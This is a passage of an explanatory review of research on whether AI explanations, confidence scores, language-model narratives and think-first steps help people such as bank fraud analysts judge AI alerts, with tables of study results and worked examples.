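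Explanations made no significant difference to either result. Against the better of the two, the average was −0.25 in experiments with explanations and −0.21 in those without. Showing a confidence level made no significant difference either, with averages of −0.12 and −0.29. These figures mostly compare different experiments, so they are weaker evidence than a direct test of the same advice with and without an explanation.

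The result depended far more on whether the person or the system was better at the task. When people were more accurate than the system, the two together did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the system was more accurate, adding a person made the results worse than using the system alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of tasks that used the same screen layout and equally accurate systems.

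| Task | People alone | System alone | People with the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. This fits the earlier example of clear and doubtful alerts, where analysts did better than the system only when they had the customer's file.

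Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text or images). AI agents found the papers and extracted the figures. People working with AI again performed worse, on average, than the better of people or AI alone. This time, however, experiments in which the AI gave an explanation showed larger gains over people working alone than experiments without one (p = 0.002).

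That result justifies more experiments, but it is too weak to support expecting a benefit. The experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways, and the researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. They also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They excluded experiments that used simple predictive models, so a study of a typical fraud score would probably not have qualified.

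| Meta-analysis | Papers | People with AI, against people alone | People with AI, against the better of the two | What explanations added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.59, with explanations | Not measured | No reliable gain over advice alone (0.07) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 74 | 0.64 | −0.23 | No significant difference |
| Haag | 27 | Better, with explanations | Not measured | A small gain over advice alone |
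| *AutoAnalysis* | 420 | 0.53 | −0.35 | Larger gains over people alone, in an exploratory test |

### How can an explanation make wrong advice more convincing?

A system can give reasons for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. The reasons listed for the 02:10 payment would make blocking it seem sensible even if the payment were genuine.

Schemmer and colleagues cite two earlier studies as evidence that explanations can make people more likely to follow wrong suggestions. One of them, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), used law-school admission questions and reviews of books and beer. Written explanations may be especially persuasive. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that people tend to believe long, plausible-sounding explanations without checking closely whether they are accurate or logical.

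An explanation can improve people's decisions just by persuading them to accept more of a system's answers, even if it doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation raises people's acceptance rate by 5 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. They accept four more right answers and one more wrong answer, for a net gain of three good decisions.

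At a bank where most alerts are false, the same push would have the opposite effect. At the 24% precision in the earlier example, 100 alerts contain 24 frauds and 76 genuine payments. If explanations led analysts to block 5 percentage points more of both, they would stop about one more fraud and four more genuine payments. The bank might still benefit if a missed fraud costs much more than a blocked genuine payment. But it could get the same result by telling staff to block more payments, and the explanations would not have helped them choose which ones to block.

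*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which people received advice from an AI system that combined several kinds of data. The advice came either as one recommendation or broken down into parts. Explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points for the single recommendation and 3.8 points for the divided one. But the effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice, so the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell the two apart. Explanations also did not measurably reduce how often people correctly overrode the system.

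### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of a system's answer from the effect of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles where they had to pick the panel that completes a pattern. Each student answered alone, then saw the system's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. The explanation was either a few lines written by a language model or a heatmap, which coloured the parts of the image that most affected the system's answer.

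| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the system's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Students answered more accurately after seeing the system's answer, though their confidence didn't rise. Adding the explanation then raised only their confidence. The fraud analysts in the 2022 experiment reacted in much the same way.

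No group got a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so the extra look itself could account for some of the added confidence. With only 27 students, the experiment could also have missed a small gain in accuracy.

In a larger experiment, one hundred students each attempted ten visual puzzles, with different kinds of help or none. The system was right on six of the puzzles. Students without help got 25% right. Those who saw the system's answer got between 54% and 61% right, and adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability of each possible answer made no reliable difference.

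When the system was wrong, students who saw written explanations rejected its answer and found the right one only 16% of the time, compared with 38% for students who saw probabilities. Explanations that persuaded students to accept wrong answers would produce this pattern, but the differences among the groups fell just short of statistical significance.

Cohen and colleagues also used the answers they had already collected to test a rule that let the system decide the clear cases. The rule accepted the system's answer when one option was far more probable than the next, and otherwise kept the student's answer. A bank's review band divides work in a similar way. The rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the students whose answers it used, but it still needs a test with new participants.

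The results were very different for logic questions like those used in American law-school admissions. Eighty other students answered ten questions each, and the system again got six right.

| What students saw | Followed right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
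| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Here the language model's explanations helped students follow right answers and recover from wrong ones. Students who read them did better than the system alone (60%), but still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

One likely reason for the contrast is that a logic question and its explanation are both in words. A student can compare each step of the argument with the question. For a visual puzzle, the student has to turn the words back into shapes and positions, which takes extra effort. Probabilities were of little use for the logic questions because the model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer.

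The experiments can't confirm this reason, because the two tasks also used different AI models. No group answered the logic questions without help, so the total benefit of the system is unknown. The paper reports identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from errors, which may be a copying mistake. The lead in accuracy was large, but each group had only 20 students, all from science and technology backgrounds.

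### When does an explanation help people find an error?

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make it easy to check the system's answers for errors. People may accept an answer because they don't think checking it is worth the effort. An explanation that is as hard to check as the original problem gives them no more reason to check.

The time a check takes matters most to the person doing it. Suppose an analyst needs five minutes, or £2 in wages, to find the note about the customer's new phone. If blocking an honest payment costs the bank £100 and 60% of such alerts are false, the search is clearly worth the bank's money. But an analyst with a daily target loses five minutes and gets none of the £100. If the screen showed the note beside the words "new device", the check would take seconds.

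In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested what people do when the evidence is easy to reach. They asked 208 online workers to review an AI system's verdicts on eight news claims, half of them wrong. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research. Two documents that the system had used were one click away on the same screen.

One group read an explanation of why the system had reached its verdict. A second group read an explanation of why it was more or less certain, for example because two documents contradicted each other. A third group saw only the system's verdict and its certainty as a percentage.

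| Explanation shown | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened every document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasons for the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

People could tell right verdicts from wrong ones fairly well, but neither explaining the verdict nor explaining the uncertainty made them significantly better at it. The researchers had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance, but they worked no better than explanations of the verdict. Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty confusing, partly because a single explanation could list both points that raised the system's certainty and points that lowered it.

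The explanations did change what people read. Participants without an explanation were much more likely to open every document. All three groups reported using the documents more often than anything else on the screen, except that the group that read about uncertainty reported using the explanation about as often. Warren and colleagues think access to the documents may have made up for the lack of an explanation.

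In a bank, reading less would save time if the explanation summarized the customer's file accurately. Otherwise, it would carry the same risk as the diagram of a model's arguments described earlier, which also made people check less. The experiment can't show how large that risk is in a bank, where staff know the work and have to find the evidence themselves.

Participants also looked for signs of quality that had little to do with accuracy. The researchers had removed source names, and some people trusted a document more because it contained statistics. An analyst might be similarly impressed by "+1.7" beside a new device.

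Sun's doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints this experiment as a chapter, so it is not a second test. The thesis adds that an explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it clear and convincing, without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A faithful explanation can also fail to help people do their jobs.

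### Pointing experts to evidence they can see

In 2024, Senoner and colleagues made a different case for explanations, arguing that they can help experts by pointing to evidence the experts can see and judge for themselves. This could explain why heatmaps did not help the students with visual puzzles. The students could see the coloured area but had no special skill in judging what it meant.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a study of expert quiz players, gives some support to this idea. In its tournaments, 23 experienced players formed teams and chose from 16 AI agents to play alongside them. On some questions, the team first agreed on its own answer, then saw suggestions from two agents, with confidence levels and explanations, and gave a final answer.

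Teams of players and AI agents did better than either did alone. When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams were 12% more likely to drop a wrong answer. The players could compare those clues with what they knew, much as an analyst could compare a reason with the customer's file. But the agents wrote their own explanations, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so the ones that cited clues may also have been better in other ways.

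Players were persuaded by quotations and by wording that resembled the question, but coherent reasoning and a good understanding of the question were better signs that an agent was right. When the players and the AI disagreed, choosing the answer with the higher confidence level worked about as well as guessing.

Agreement from an agent could also mislead teams. Overall, teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in only 3.9% of opportunities, but this rose to 64.5% when one of the two agents repeated the team's own wrong answer and the other gave the correct one. In a bank, an analyst who already suspects a customer could take a high score as confirmation and give too little weight to a note that explains the payment.

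The tournament also tested delegation, or letting a system act before anyone has seen its answer. On another type of question, an agent could answer on the team's behalf, and the team lost points if the answer was wrong. Teams could "mute" an agent to stop it from answering for the rest of the game. Eight of the nine teams scored higher by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active.

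Teams were less good at choosing when to mute an agent. Gor and colleagues compared each decision with the best possible one, which they could calculate only afterwards. Teams muted an agent too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. When they muted one too early, it was by about ten questions in a twenty-question game, so they lost the help of a useful agent.

A bank makes a similar choice when it lets a system block payments automatically. The players learned at once whether an agent was right, but a bank's managers get late and incomplete feedback, so they could be even slower to notice that they should take a decision back from the system.

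### Would a payment alert meet these conditions?

Unlike a logic question, a payment alert usually doesn't contain everything needed to find a mistake in the reasoning. The reasons for the 870 score are true whether or not the payment is fraudulent, so an analyst can check them all and still not know whether the alert is false.

The table applies this to the 02:10 payment.

| What the screen shows | How the analyst would check it | Could the check settle the case? |
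| --- | --- | --- |
| "The payee is new" | Look at the payment record | No, because honest customers also pay new people |
| "The device is new" | Look at the device record | No, because the device is new whoever owns it |
| "The device is new. The customer reported a new phone last week", with a link to the note | Open the note and see how the bank confirmed her identity | Often |
| "Five other customers paid this payee this week", with a link to any complaints | Open the complaints | Sometimes |

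The two statements at the top are easy to check, but checking them can't reveal an error in the score. This could be why feature attributions helped the fraud analysts so little.

The two with links come closer to meeting both conditions. They take the analyst straight to evidence that the model may not have used and that an experienced analyst knows how to judge. To rule out the possibility that a thief made the report, the analyst would also check whether the bank spoke to the customer on her old number or received the message through the account itself.

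Some cases would meet neither condition. If a fraudster has talked the customer into paying, she may be using her own phone and password. The deciding evidence is what somebody told her, which isn't in any record. The screen could help most by prompting staff to ring her and suggesting a question to ask, such as how she got the payee's account details.

This argument comes from experiments on other tasks. To test it, a bank could show analysts the same alerts with the model's reasons alone, with links to the relevant evidence alone, and with both. If analysts did as well with the links alone as with both, the bank would know that the evidence had helped and the explanation had not.

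### Control rooms, baggage checks and face matches

None of the individual experiments described here recruited security staff, but the same conditions apply to their alerts. For example, monitoring software might report that an employee's account copied 4,000 files at 03:00. An explanation that the hour and volume are unusual would only repeat the alert. A link to an approved maintenance job for that account would give the analyst something to check, although an intruder could be using the job as cover.

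Explanations look more promising in baggage screening, because the evidence is in the image. A box around a suspicious shape shows a trained screener where to look, and the screener can judge the shape directly. But the screener may then look less carefully at the rest of the bag, so a fair test would include bags in which the software has marked a harmless object and missed a weapon.

Face matching also shows the operator the evidence, usually as two photographs side by side. But two strangers can look alike, and a poor camera image may not contain enough detail to tell them apart. Marking the eyes and nose as the reason for a match would not add any detail.

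A high match score can mislead the operator because it measures how similar two images are, not the chance that the alert is correct. Suppose 10,000 people enter a shop and five are on its watchlist. The software flags four of the five and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, or about ten people. Only four of the 14 alerts are correct, a precision of 29%, even if all 14 have similarity scores above 95%.

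A false face-recognition match can cause immediate harm. In 2023 the US consumer-protection regulator, the Federal Trade Commission, brought a complaint against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over software that had wrongly flagged shoppers. A fraud analyst who doubts an alert can call the customer and release the money later, but a shop worker has to decide whether to confront someone standing a few metres away, and an apology doesn't undo a public accusation. For such an alert, telling the worker that "10 of the last 14 matches were wrong" would probably be more useful than listing the matching features.

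## Are explanations written by language models easier to use, and are they accurate?

A language model can turn a list of SHAP contributions into a few plain sentences, so the analyst doesn't have to interpret a chart. But it can get a number wrong, leave out a reason or add a suspicion that the data doesn't support. Much of the research on these explanations has measured whether people like them, and fewer studies have checked whether they are accurate or help people make better decisions.

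### From a score to a paragraph at OCBC

OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses such narratives on live alerts. Its staff describe the system in *Detection, Attribution, Narration*. It looks for money mules, so it scores customers instead of single payments. An alert goes through six steps:

1. A machine-learning model scores the customer using 280 measurements, such as how many people paid into the account in the past 180 days.
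2. Platt scaling, the S-shaped conversion described earlier, turns the score into a probability that the customer is a mule.
3. The bank raises an alert if the probability is 0.8 or more. The system scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts can investigate about 100.
4. SHAP divides the score among the measurements, and the software keeps the ten largest contributions, whether they raised or lowered the score.
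5. A language model receives those ten contributions, along with the customer's figures, typical figures for comparison and a plain description of each measurement. Its instructions are to write simply, use only these ten measurements, avoid speculation and name the measurements behind each red flag.
6. An analyst reads the narrative, investigates the customer and either confirms or clears the alert.

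The narratives replaced SHAP charts. A bar on such a chart might be labeled "txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum", with a value of +0.34. The paper's plain version is "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline". An analyst can understand this wording without learning the label, but the wording leaves out the size of the contribution. "A sudden spike" sounds like much stronger evidence than a value of +0.34, which multiplies the odds by 1.4 and would raise a 50% chance to 58%.

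One of the two complete narratives printed in the paper has a more serious problem. The language model wrote that a customer had five open accounts and "has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)", and that this could point to "an attempt to use established accounts for illicit purposes". However, the system's most influential measurement is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the 32 years may be the customer's age rather than the age of the accounts. The paper doesn't print the figures behind the narrative, so readers can't check. Even if the accounts are that old, no measurement can show what the customer intends to do with them, and the model's instructions ruled out speculation.

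Four of that narrative's six sentences mention the recent rise in activity, so a hurried reader could count one reason as several. The output format also consists entirely of red flags, each with a reason and its evidence. The ten contributions can include facts that lowered the score, but the format has no obvious place for them.

The analyst confirmed that this customer was a money mule, so an alert can be right even when its narrative is doubtful. A high rate of confirmed alerts therefore doesn't show that the narratives are accurate.

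### How accurate were OCBC's narratives?

OCBC compared three language models on 20 alerts before choosing one. Independent evaluators scored each narrative from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| Language model | Factual accuracy | Completeness | Seconds per alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.20 | 2.90 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.65 | 3.30 | 20.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 2.55 | 2.80 | 40.4 |

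The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate and fastest of the three models. It wrote fewer red flags per alert than Qwen (2.80 versus 3.35), which helps explain its lower mark for completeness. A mark of 4.20 is an opinion about a whole narrative, so it doesn't mean that 84% of the statements were correct.

All three models misinterpreted the ratio of money coming in to money going out and overstated the size of contributions, occasionally by a factor of ten. If a narrative gives +0.34 as +3.4, a fact that multiplied the odds by 1.4 appears to have multiplied them by 30. Ordinary software could catch this error by comparing each number in the narrative with the SHAP output. OCBC tightened the instructions and has people review narratives from time to time, but according to the paper, some misleading statements will still get through.

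All 20 customers were confirmed mules, so the test can't show what the models write about innocent customers, where a convincing story could do the most harm.

### Did the narratives improve the results?

During the system's first month in use, the analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. Alerts also rose from 211 to 302 a month. That works out to about 269 confirmed mules a month instead of 129, and about 33 false alerts instead of 82.

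That is a large improvement, but nobody can tell how much of it came from the narratives, because the bank changed the detector and the explanation at the same time and no analysts used the new detector without the narratives. The detector could account for the whole gain, since it weighs hundreds of measurements together instead of checking them one at a time as the old rules did.

OCBC's 89% success rate comes from reviews by the same analysts who read the narratives, so persuasive narratives could have inflated it. If 82 of 100 flagged customers were mules and the narratives led analysts to confirm seven innocent customers as well, the bank would still record 89%. Police orders to seize a customer's money, which OCBC uses to train the detector, would be a more independent check.

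The three analysts said that the narratives took less mental effort than the charts and helped them quickly judge whether an alert was plausible. They also liked being able to pick out customers who had moved little money so far but were worth watching for a few weeks. The paper reports these opinions but doesn't include timings or a comparison of the analysts' decisions with and without the narratives.

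The probabilities behind the alerts look accurate in the range analysts see. Over four weeks in December 2025, the expected calibration error was about 8 percentage points (0.079) for all reviewed cases and about 2 points (0.021) for those at or above the 0.8 threshold. In the largest group, 102 cases with probabilities around 97%, the probabilities closely matched the analysts' verdicts.

No group below the threshold had more than eight cases, so the overall figure is weak evidence about low scores. The bank also knew the outcome only for customers someone had reviewed, out of the tens of thousands it scored.

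### Do people find narratives easier to use?

In a pilot study reported in *LLMs for XAI*, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024) showed 20 online participants narratives and SHAP charts explaining predictions about house prices and school results. Twelve preferred the narratives, four preferred the charts and the rest had no preference. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* credits the preference for narratives to a system called Explingo, but it comes from this earlier pilot by members of the same research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

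Participants also rated the narratives higher than the charts for helping them know when to trust the algorithm, with averages of 3.86 and 3.09 out of 5. The pilot did not test whether they could actually tell when to trust it. The researchers had also selected the narratives they rated best, so the narratives a bank generates every day might get lower ratings.

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) measured both understanding and opinion. In one survey, 66 members of the public found narratives about an AI system's predictions convincing 93% of the time. In another, 68 people played a bank employee reviewing credit decisions and answered each kind of question twice, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

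| Question | With a narrative | With a SHAP chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which summary best describes the model's reasons? | 84% correct | 34% correct |
| How would changing two facts affect the decision? | 65% correct | 49% correct |
| Which statement matches the explanation? | 68% correct | 62% correct |
| Would you approve the credit? | 44% agreed with the model | 44% agreed with the model |

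The first two differences were statistically significant. The gain on the first question may be partly because the language model had to end every narrative with a summary. Still, people understood the credit model's reasoning better from text than from a chart. Their credit decisions matched the model's equally often with both formats.

In the same survey, 72% of people preferred narratives for speed, but answering took about 11% longer with a narrative than with a chart. A bank that chose narratives to save time would need to measure how long staff take with each format as well as ask which they prefer.

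The study's narratives differ from those a bank would get because the researchers told the language model whether each prediction had turned out to be correct. A bank could not supply this for a new alert, and a model told that a prediction was wrong may describe it more cautiously.

### Convincing text and unchanged accuracy

A later experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), looked directly at decisions. It asked 320 online participants to predict either whether a person's income was above a certain level or whether a student would pass a course. Each participant judged 20 cases while seeing a language model's prediction, and found out after each case whether they had been right. One group saw only the prediction, while the others also saw a narrative explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely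 persuasive style.

None of the narratives made people significantly more accurate. Participants who read neutral narratives followed the model more often than those who saw only its prediction, but much of the increase came from cases where the model was wrong. The extremely persuasive style didn't raise reliance further, perhaps because people found it unconvincing, and it slowed their decisions.

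A bank therefore can't prevent over-reliance just by asking for a neutral tone, since the neutral narratives had the clearest effect on how often people followed the model. The language model in this experiment made the predictions itself and then generated arguments for them, whereas the one at OCBC describes another model's score. A narrative that reports real SHAP contributions might have a different effect, but the experiments with fraud analysts give little reason to expect the contributions themselves to help much.

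Length can make an answer more convincing too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. The answers came with a long explanation, a short one or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". For one of the models, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words. People gave higher estimates after short explanations than after the bare phrase, and the highest after long explanations.

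The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers randomly paired right answers with wrong ones and calculated how often a person had given the right one a higher estimate. Guessing would score 50%. People scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare phrase, a difference too small to matter. OCBC's narrative about the 32 years is roughly 120 words, about the same length as the long explanations in this experiment.

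The models' internal probabilities contained useful information that their ordinary explanations left out. On the same measure, those probabilities scored 75–78%, while a separate group of 122 people who read the explanations scored about 59–60%. Steyvers and colleagues then selected the responses whose wording matched the model's probability, such as those that said "I am not sure" when the probability was low. People's estimates were closer to the truth for these responses, but they didn't answer more questions correctly. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer when they doubted the model.

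### Fluent, faithful or true?

An explanation can read well but misstate the factors behind the model's score, and even if it describes them correctly, it may be wrong about the customer. The contributions given earlier for the 02:10 payment illustrate these differences.

| Sentence in a narrative | Faithful to the score? | Supported by the bank's records? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "The new payee and new device raised the score most." | Yes | Yes |
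| "Her eight years as a customer add to the suspicion." | No, they lowered the score | Only the eight years |
| "She reported a new phone last week." | No, the model didn't use the note | Yes |
| "A thief has taken over her account." | No, the model put the chance of fraud at 40% | No |

All four sentences are easy to read and written in the same style. A narrative could put the sentence about the phone under a separate label, such as "from the customer's file", so that readers don't mistake it for one of the model's reasons.

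Errors like these also occur in published examples. Martens and colleagues print a narrative in which the language model describes a loan applicant as a homeowner, although he rents according to the data beside it. Five of the 36 data scientists they surveyed pointed out that the narratives made assumptions beyond the facts. *How good is my story?* (2024) explains that assumptions a language model draws from its general knowledge are hard to check because the SHAP values contain nothing to compare them with.

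Trying to improve an explanation's style can make it less accurate. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used one language model to write narratives from SHAP contributions and another to grade them. They defined "fluency" as how closely a narrative matched the style of samples written by people.

| Samples given to the writing model | Narratives graded accurate | Fluency, out of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
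| None | 100% | 2.5 |
| Five written by people | 78% | 3.6 |
| One written by a person, three already approved by the grader | 95% | 3.7 |

Some of the apparent errors were mistakes by the grader. It gave every narrative about one set of computer files zero for accuracy, probably because phrases such as "larger file size" compare a file with others that the grader had no data on. Claims like "a relatively high number of accounts" have the same problem. OCBC gives its language model the typical figures for each measurement, and a grader could use the same figures to check these comparisons.

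Zytek and colleagues suggest hiding any narrative that gets a poor grade and showing the chart instead. This is a sensible precaution for a bank, but it depends on the grader's accuracy. In tests on 50 narratives, some with known errors and some without, the grader agreed with people's verdicts on accuracy 96% of the time. It checked whether the narratives matched the SHAP contributions, so the alert could still be wrong even if its narrative got a perfect grade.

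### Can a language model be made to show its evidence?

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* proposes a stricter design for money-laundering alerts. The language model recommends whether to dismiss, monitor or escalate each alert, and explains why. Software first collects the relevant transactions, customer details, bank policies and similar past cases, and gives each item an ID number. The language model must cite these items in every paragraph. It must also list the evidence that supports the suspicion separately from the evidence that contradicts it or is missing.

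For the 02:10 payment, the supporting evidence would be the new payee and device, and the contradicting evidence would be the note about the customer's phone. The missing item might be a record of how the bank checked that the customer, not a thief, had reported the phone. Unlike a list of red flags, this explanation would show the analyst the best reason to clear the payment as well as the reasons to stop it.

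A second program checks that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match the records. If either check fails, it sends the draft back for correction. The counterfactual checks described earlier come last. They remove a key item and run the case again.

The paper compares three versions of the design.

| Measure | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
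| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cited items that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited items contain the stated facts | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Explanations that changed properly when a key item was removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
| Rate of wrong amounts, dates or totals | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Rate of invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |

Most of the improvement in citations came from giving the model evidence to cite. The counterfactual checks had more effect on whether the explanation changed with the evidence. It is unclear why 38% of the citations in the first version referred to items that didn't exist, since the paper describes applying the program that rejects invented citations to all three versions.

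Analysts still have to check the explanations from even the best version. If 12% of sentences lack support, an eight-sentence explanation will contain about one unsupported sentence on average. The support measure can also miss errors, because it is based on whether the stated names, amounts and dates appear in the cited item. A sentence could cite the correct £2,400 payment and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

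An unchanged recommendation in the removal test is not always an error. If three separate facts each justify escalating an alert, the recommendation should stay the same when one is removed. A bank would therefore have to look at the individual cases before treating the remaining 24% as failures.

The tests used artificial alerts, mainly from a public set of 20,000 modelled on data from the bank Spar Nord. The researchers assembled the policy documents and generated the summaries of past cases. All the measures were automatic, and no analysts used the system. The best version had a precision of 53%, so nearly half the alerts it escalated were not suspicious, and each of those came with an explanation and citations. It is not known how often such an explanation would mislead an investigator.

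### Drafting reports for the authorities

Some developers also want language models to write the suspicious activity report. This could save a lot of time. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites an official US estimate that the final stages of a report take between 25 and 315 minutes. But if the model invents a detail, the report could mislead the police about a customer.

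The researchers first gave case data directly to general-purpose language models. The drafts were coherent for simple cases but unreliable for those with several suspects, overlapping crimes and long transaction histories. The models invented interactions and transactions even when instructed not to add anything. Checking and correcting the drafts took up all the time that generating them had saved.

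Co-Investigator AI uses several specialised programs. Some look for particular signs of crime, one writes the draft, and another compares the draft's amounts, dates and names with the original data. An investigator then edits the draft. Six investigators from a financial technology company rated the drafts, on average, 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency.

Naik and colleagues present the second rating as a time saving of around 61%. They calculated this by dividing the rating, 3.06, by 5, and the paper reports no measured times to support it. By this method, the system would appear to save 20% of investigators' time even if they had all chosen the lowest rating of 1.

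## How can a bank train its staff and test whether its display works?

The display is only one influence on how an analyst handles an alert. A bank also decides whether the analyst sees the score before or after reading the customer's file, how much practice and feedback the analyst gets, and which mistakes managers notice.

### Should analysts decide before they see the score?

An analyst who sees a score of 870 before opening the customer's file may read the file looking for signs of fraud. One remedy is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where staff use checklists or have to consider another diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

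Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps on 199 online workers in the United States. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI system suggested what to replace, and its suggestions were correct for three-quarters of the meals. In one version, participants chose first and could change their answer after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for it, and in a third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately or had no help.

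| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No help | Suggestion shown immediately | With a think-first step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the system when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

The think-first steps made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but accuracy across all the meals hardly changed. Judging by the figures, people did slightly worse when the system was right, with about 67% correct instead of 72%, so the steps also made them doubt some good advice. When the system was wrong, people who had to think first still did far worse than people who had no system.

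Participants rated the think-first versions as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted these versions slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, though both differences could be due to chance. For a team that reviews 1,000 payments a day, the 30-second wait would add up to more than eight hours a day, unless analysts spent the time reading the file.

The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding thought, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement on the meals the system got wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

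In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the decide-first version with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and flagged those at 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the tool's output from the start, and the other eight saw it only after recording their own answers.

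The radiologists who answered first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings where experts disagree least, they were 94% accurate when the tool was right and 66% accurate when it was wrong, compared with 96% and 62% for the other group. Over all findings, the two groups were about equally accurate (90% and 91%), and the tool alone was more accurate than both (94%).

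Once the radiologists had recorded an answer, they rarely changed it. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, and changed their minds on about 5% of the findings where the tool disagreed with them. They also found the tool less useful than the other group did. Answering first didn't seem to slow them down, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that the experiment could have missed a difference.

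The flag also influenced the radiologists who saw it from the start. They reported 20% of the findings that the tool scored at 55–59%, just below its 60% threshold, and 48% of those it scored at 60–65%. Among the radiologists who answered before seeing the flag, the rise was smaller, from 25% to 40%. A bank's threshold could similarly lead staff to treat two payments differently when their risk is almost the same.

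Think-first steps don't always reduce over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three such steps failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, especially among people who don't enjoy demanding thought.

Deciding before seeing the score makes most sense when the analyst has evidence the system lacks. On the 02:10 payment, an analyst who opened the file before seeing the score of 870 would read the note about the new phone without being influenced by the score. When the analyst has only the data the model used, deciding first could make them stick to a worse answer. A bank could therefore ask for a first decision only when the file contains evidence the model did not use, such as a recent note or call.

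Before the analyst blocks a payment, a lighter prompt would ask them to name the most likely innocent explanation and say what rules it out. This adapts the medical practice of considering another diagnosis, but none of these experiments tested it on payments.

### Do warnings and training courses help?

A warning is easier to add than an extra step. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to play clinicians and classify invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI system helped them but repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. In the first experiment, with 175 students, some learned that the system was wrong 20% of the time, others learned that it was right 80% of the time, and the rest learned nothing about its accuracy. Students who saw the error rate were less inclined to follow wrong suggestions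 than those who saw the success rate.

In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased made students less likely to repeat the system's mistakes later, when they were working alone. But in the third experiment, students who had the system's help made more errors than students without it, despite the protection the warning gave.

The samples were easy to classify without help, so the students lost little by doubting the system. An analyst would lose more by doubting a useful fraud score, so a bank that adds a warning should check whether staff begin to reject correct alerts as well as wrong ones.

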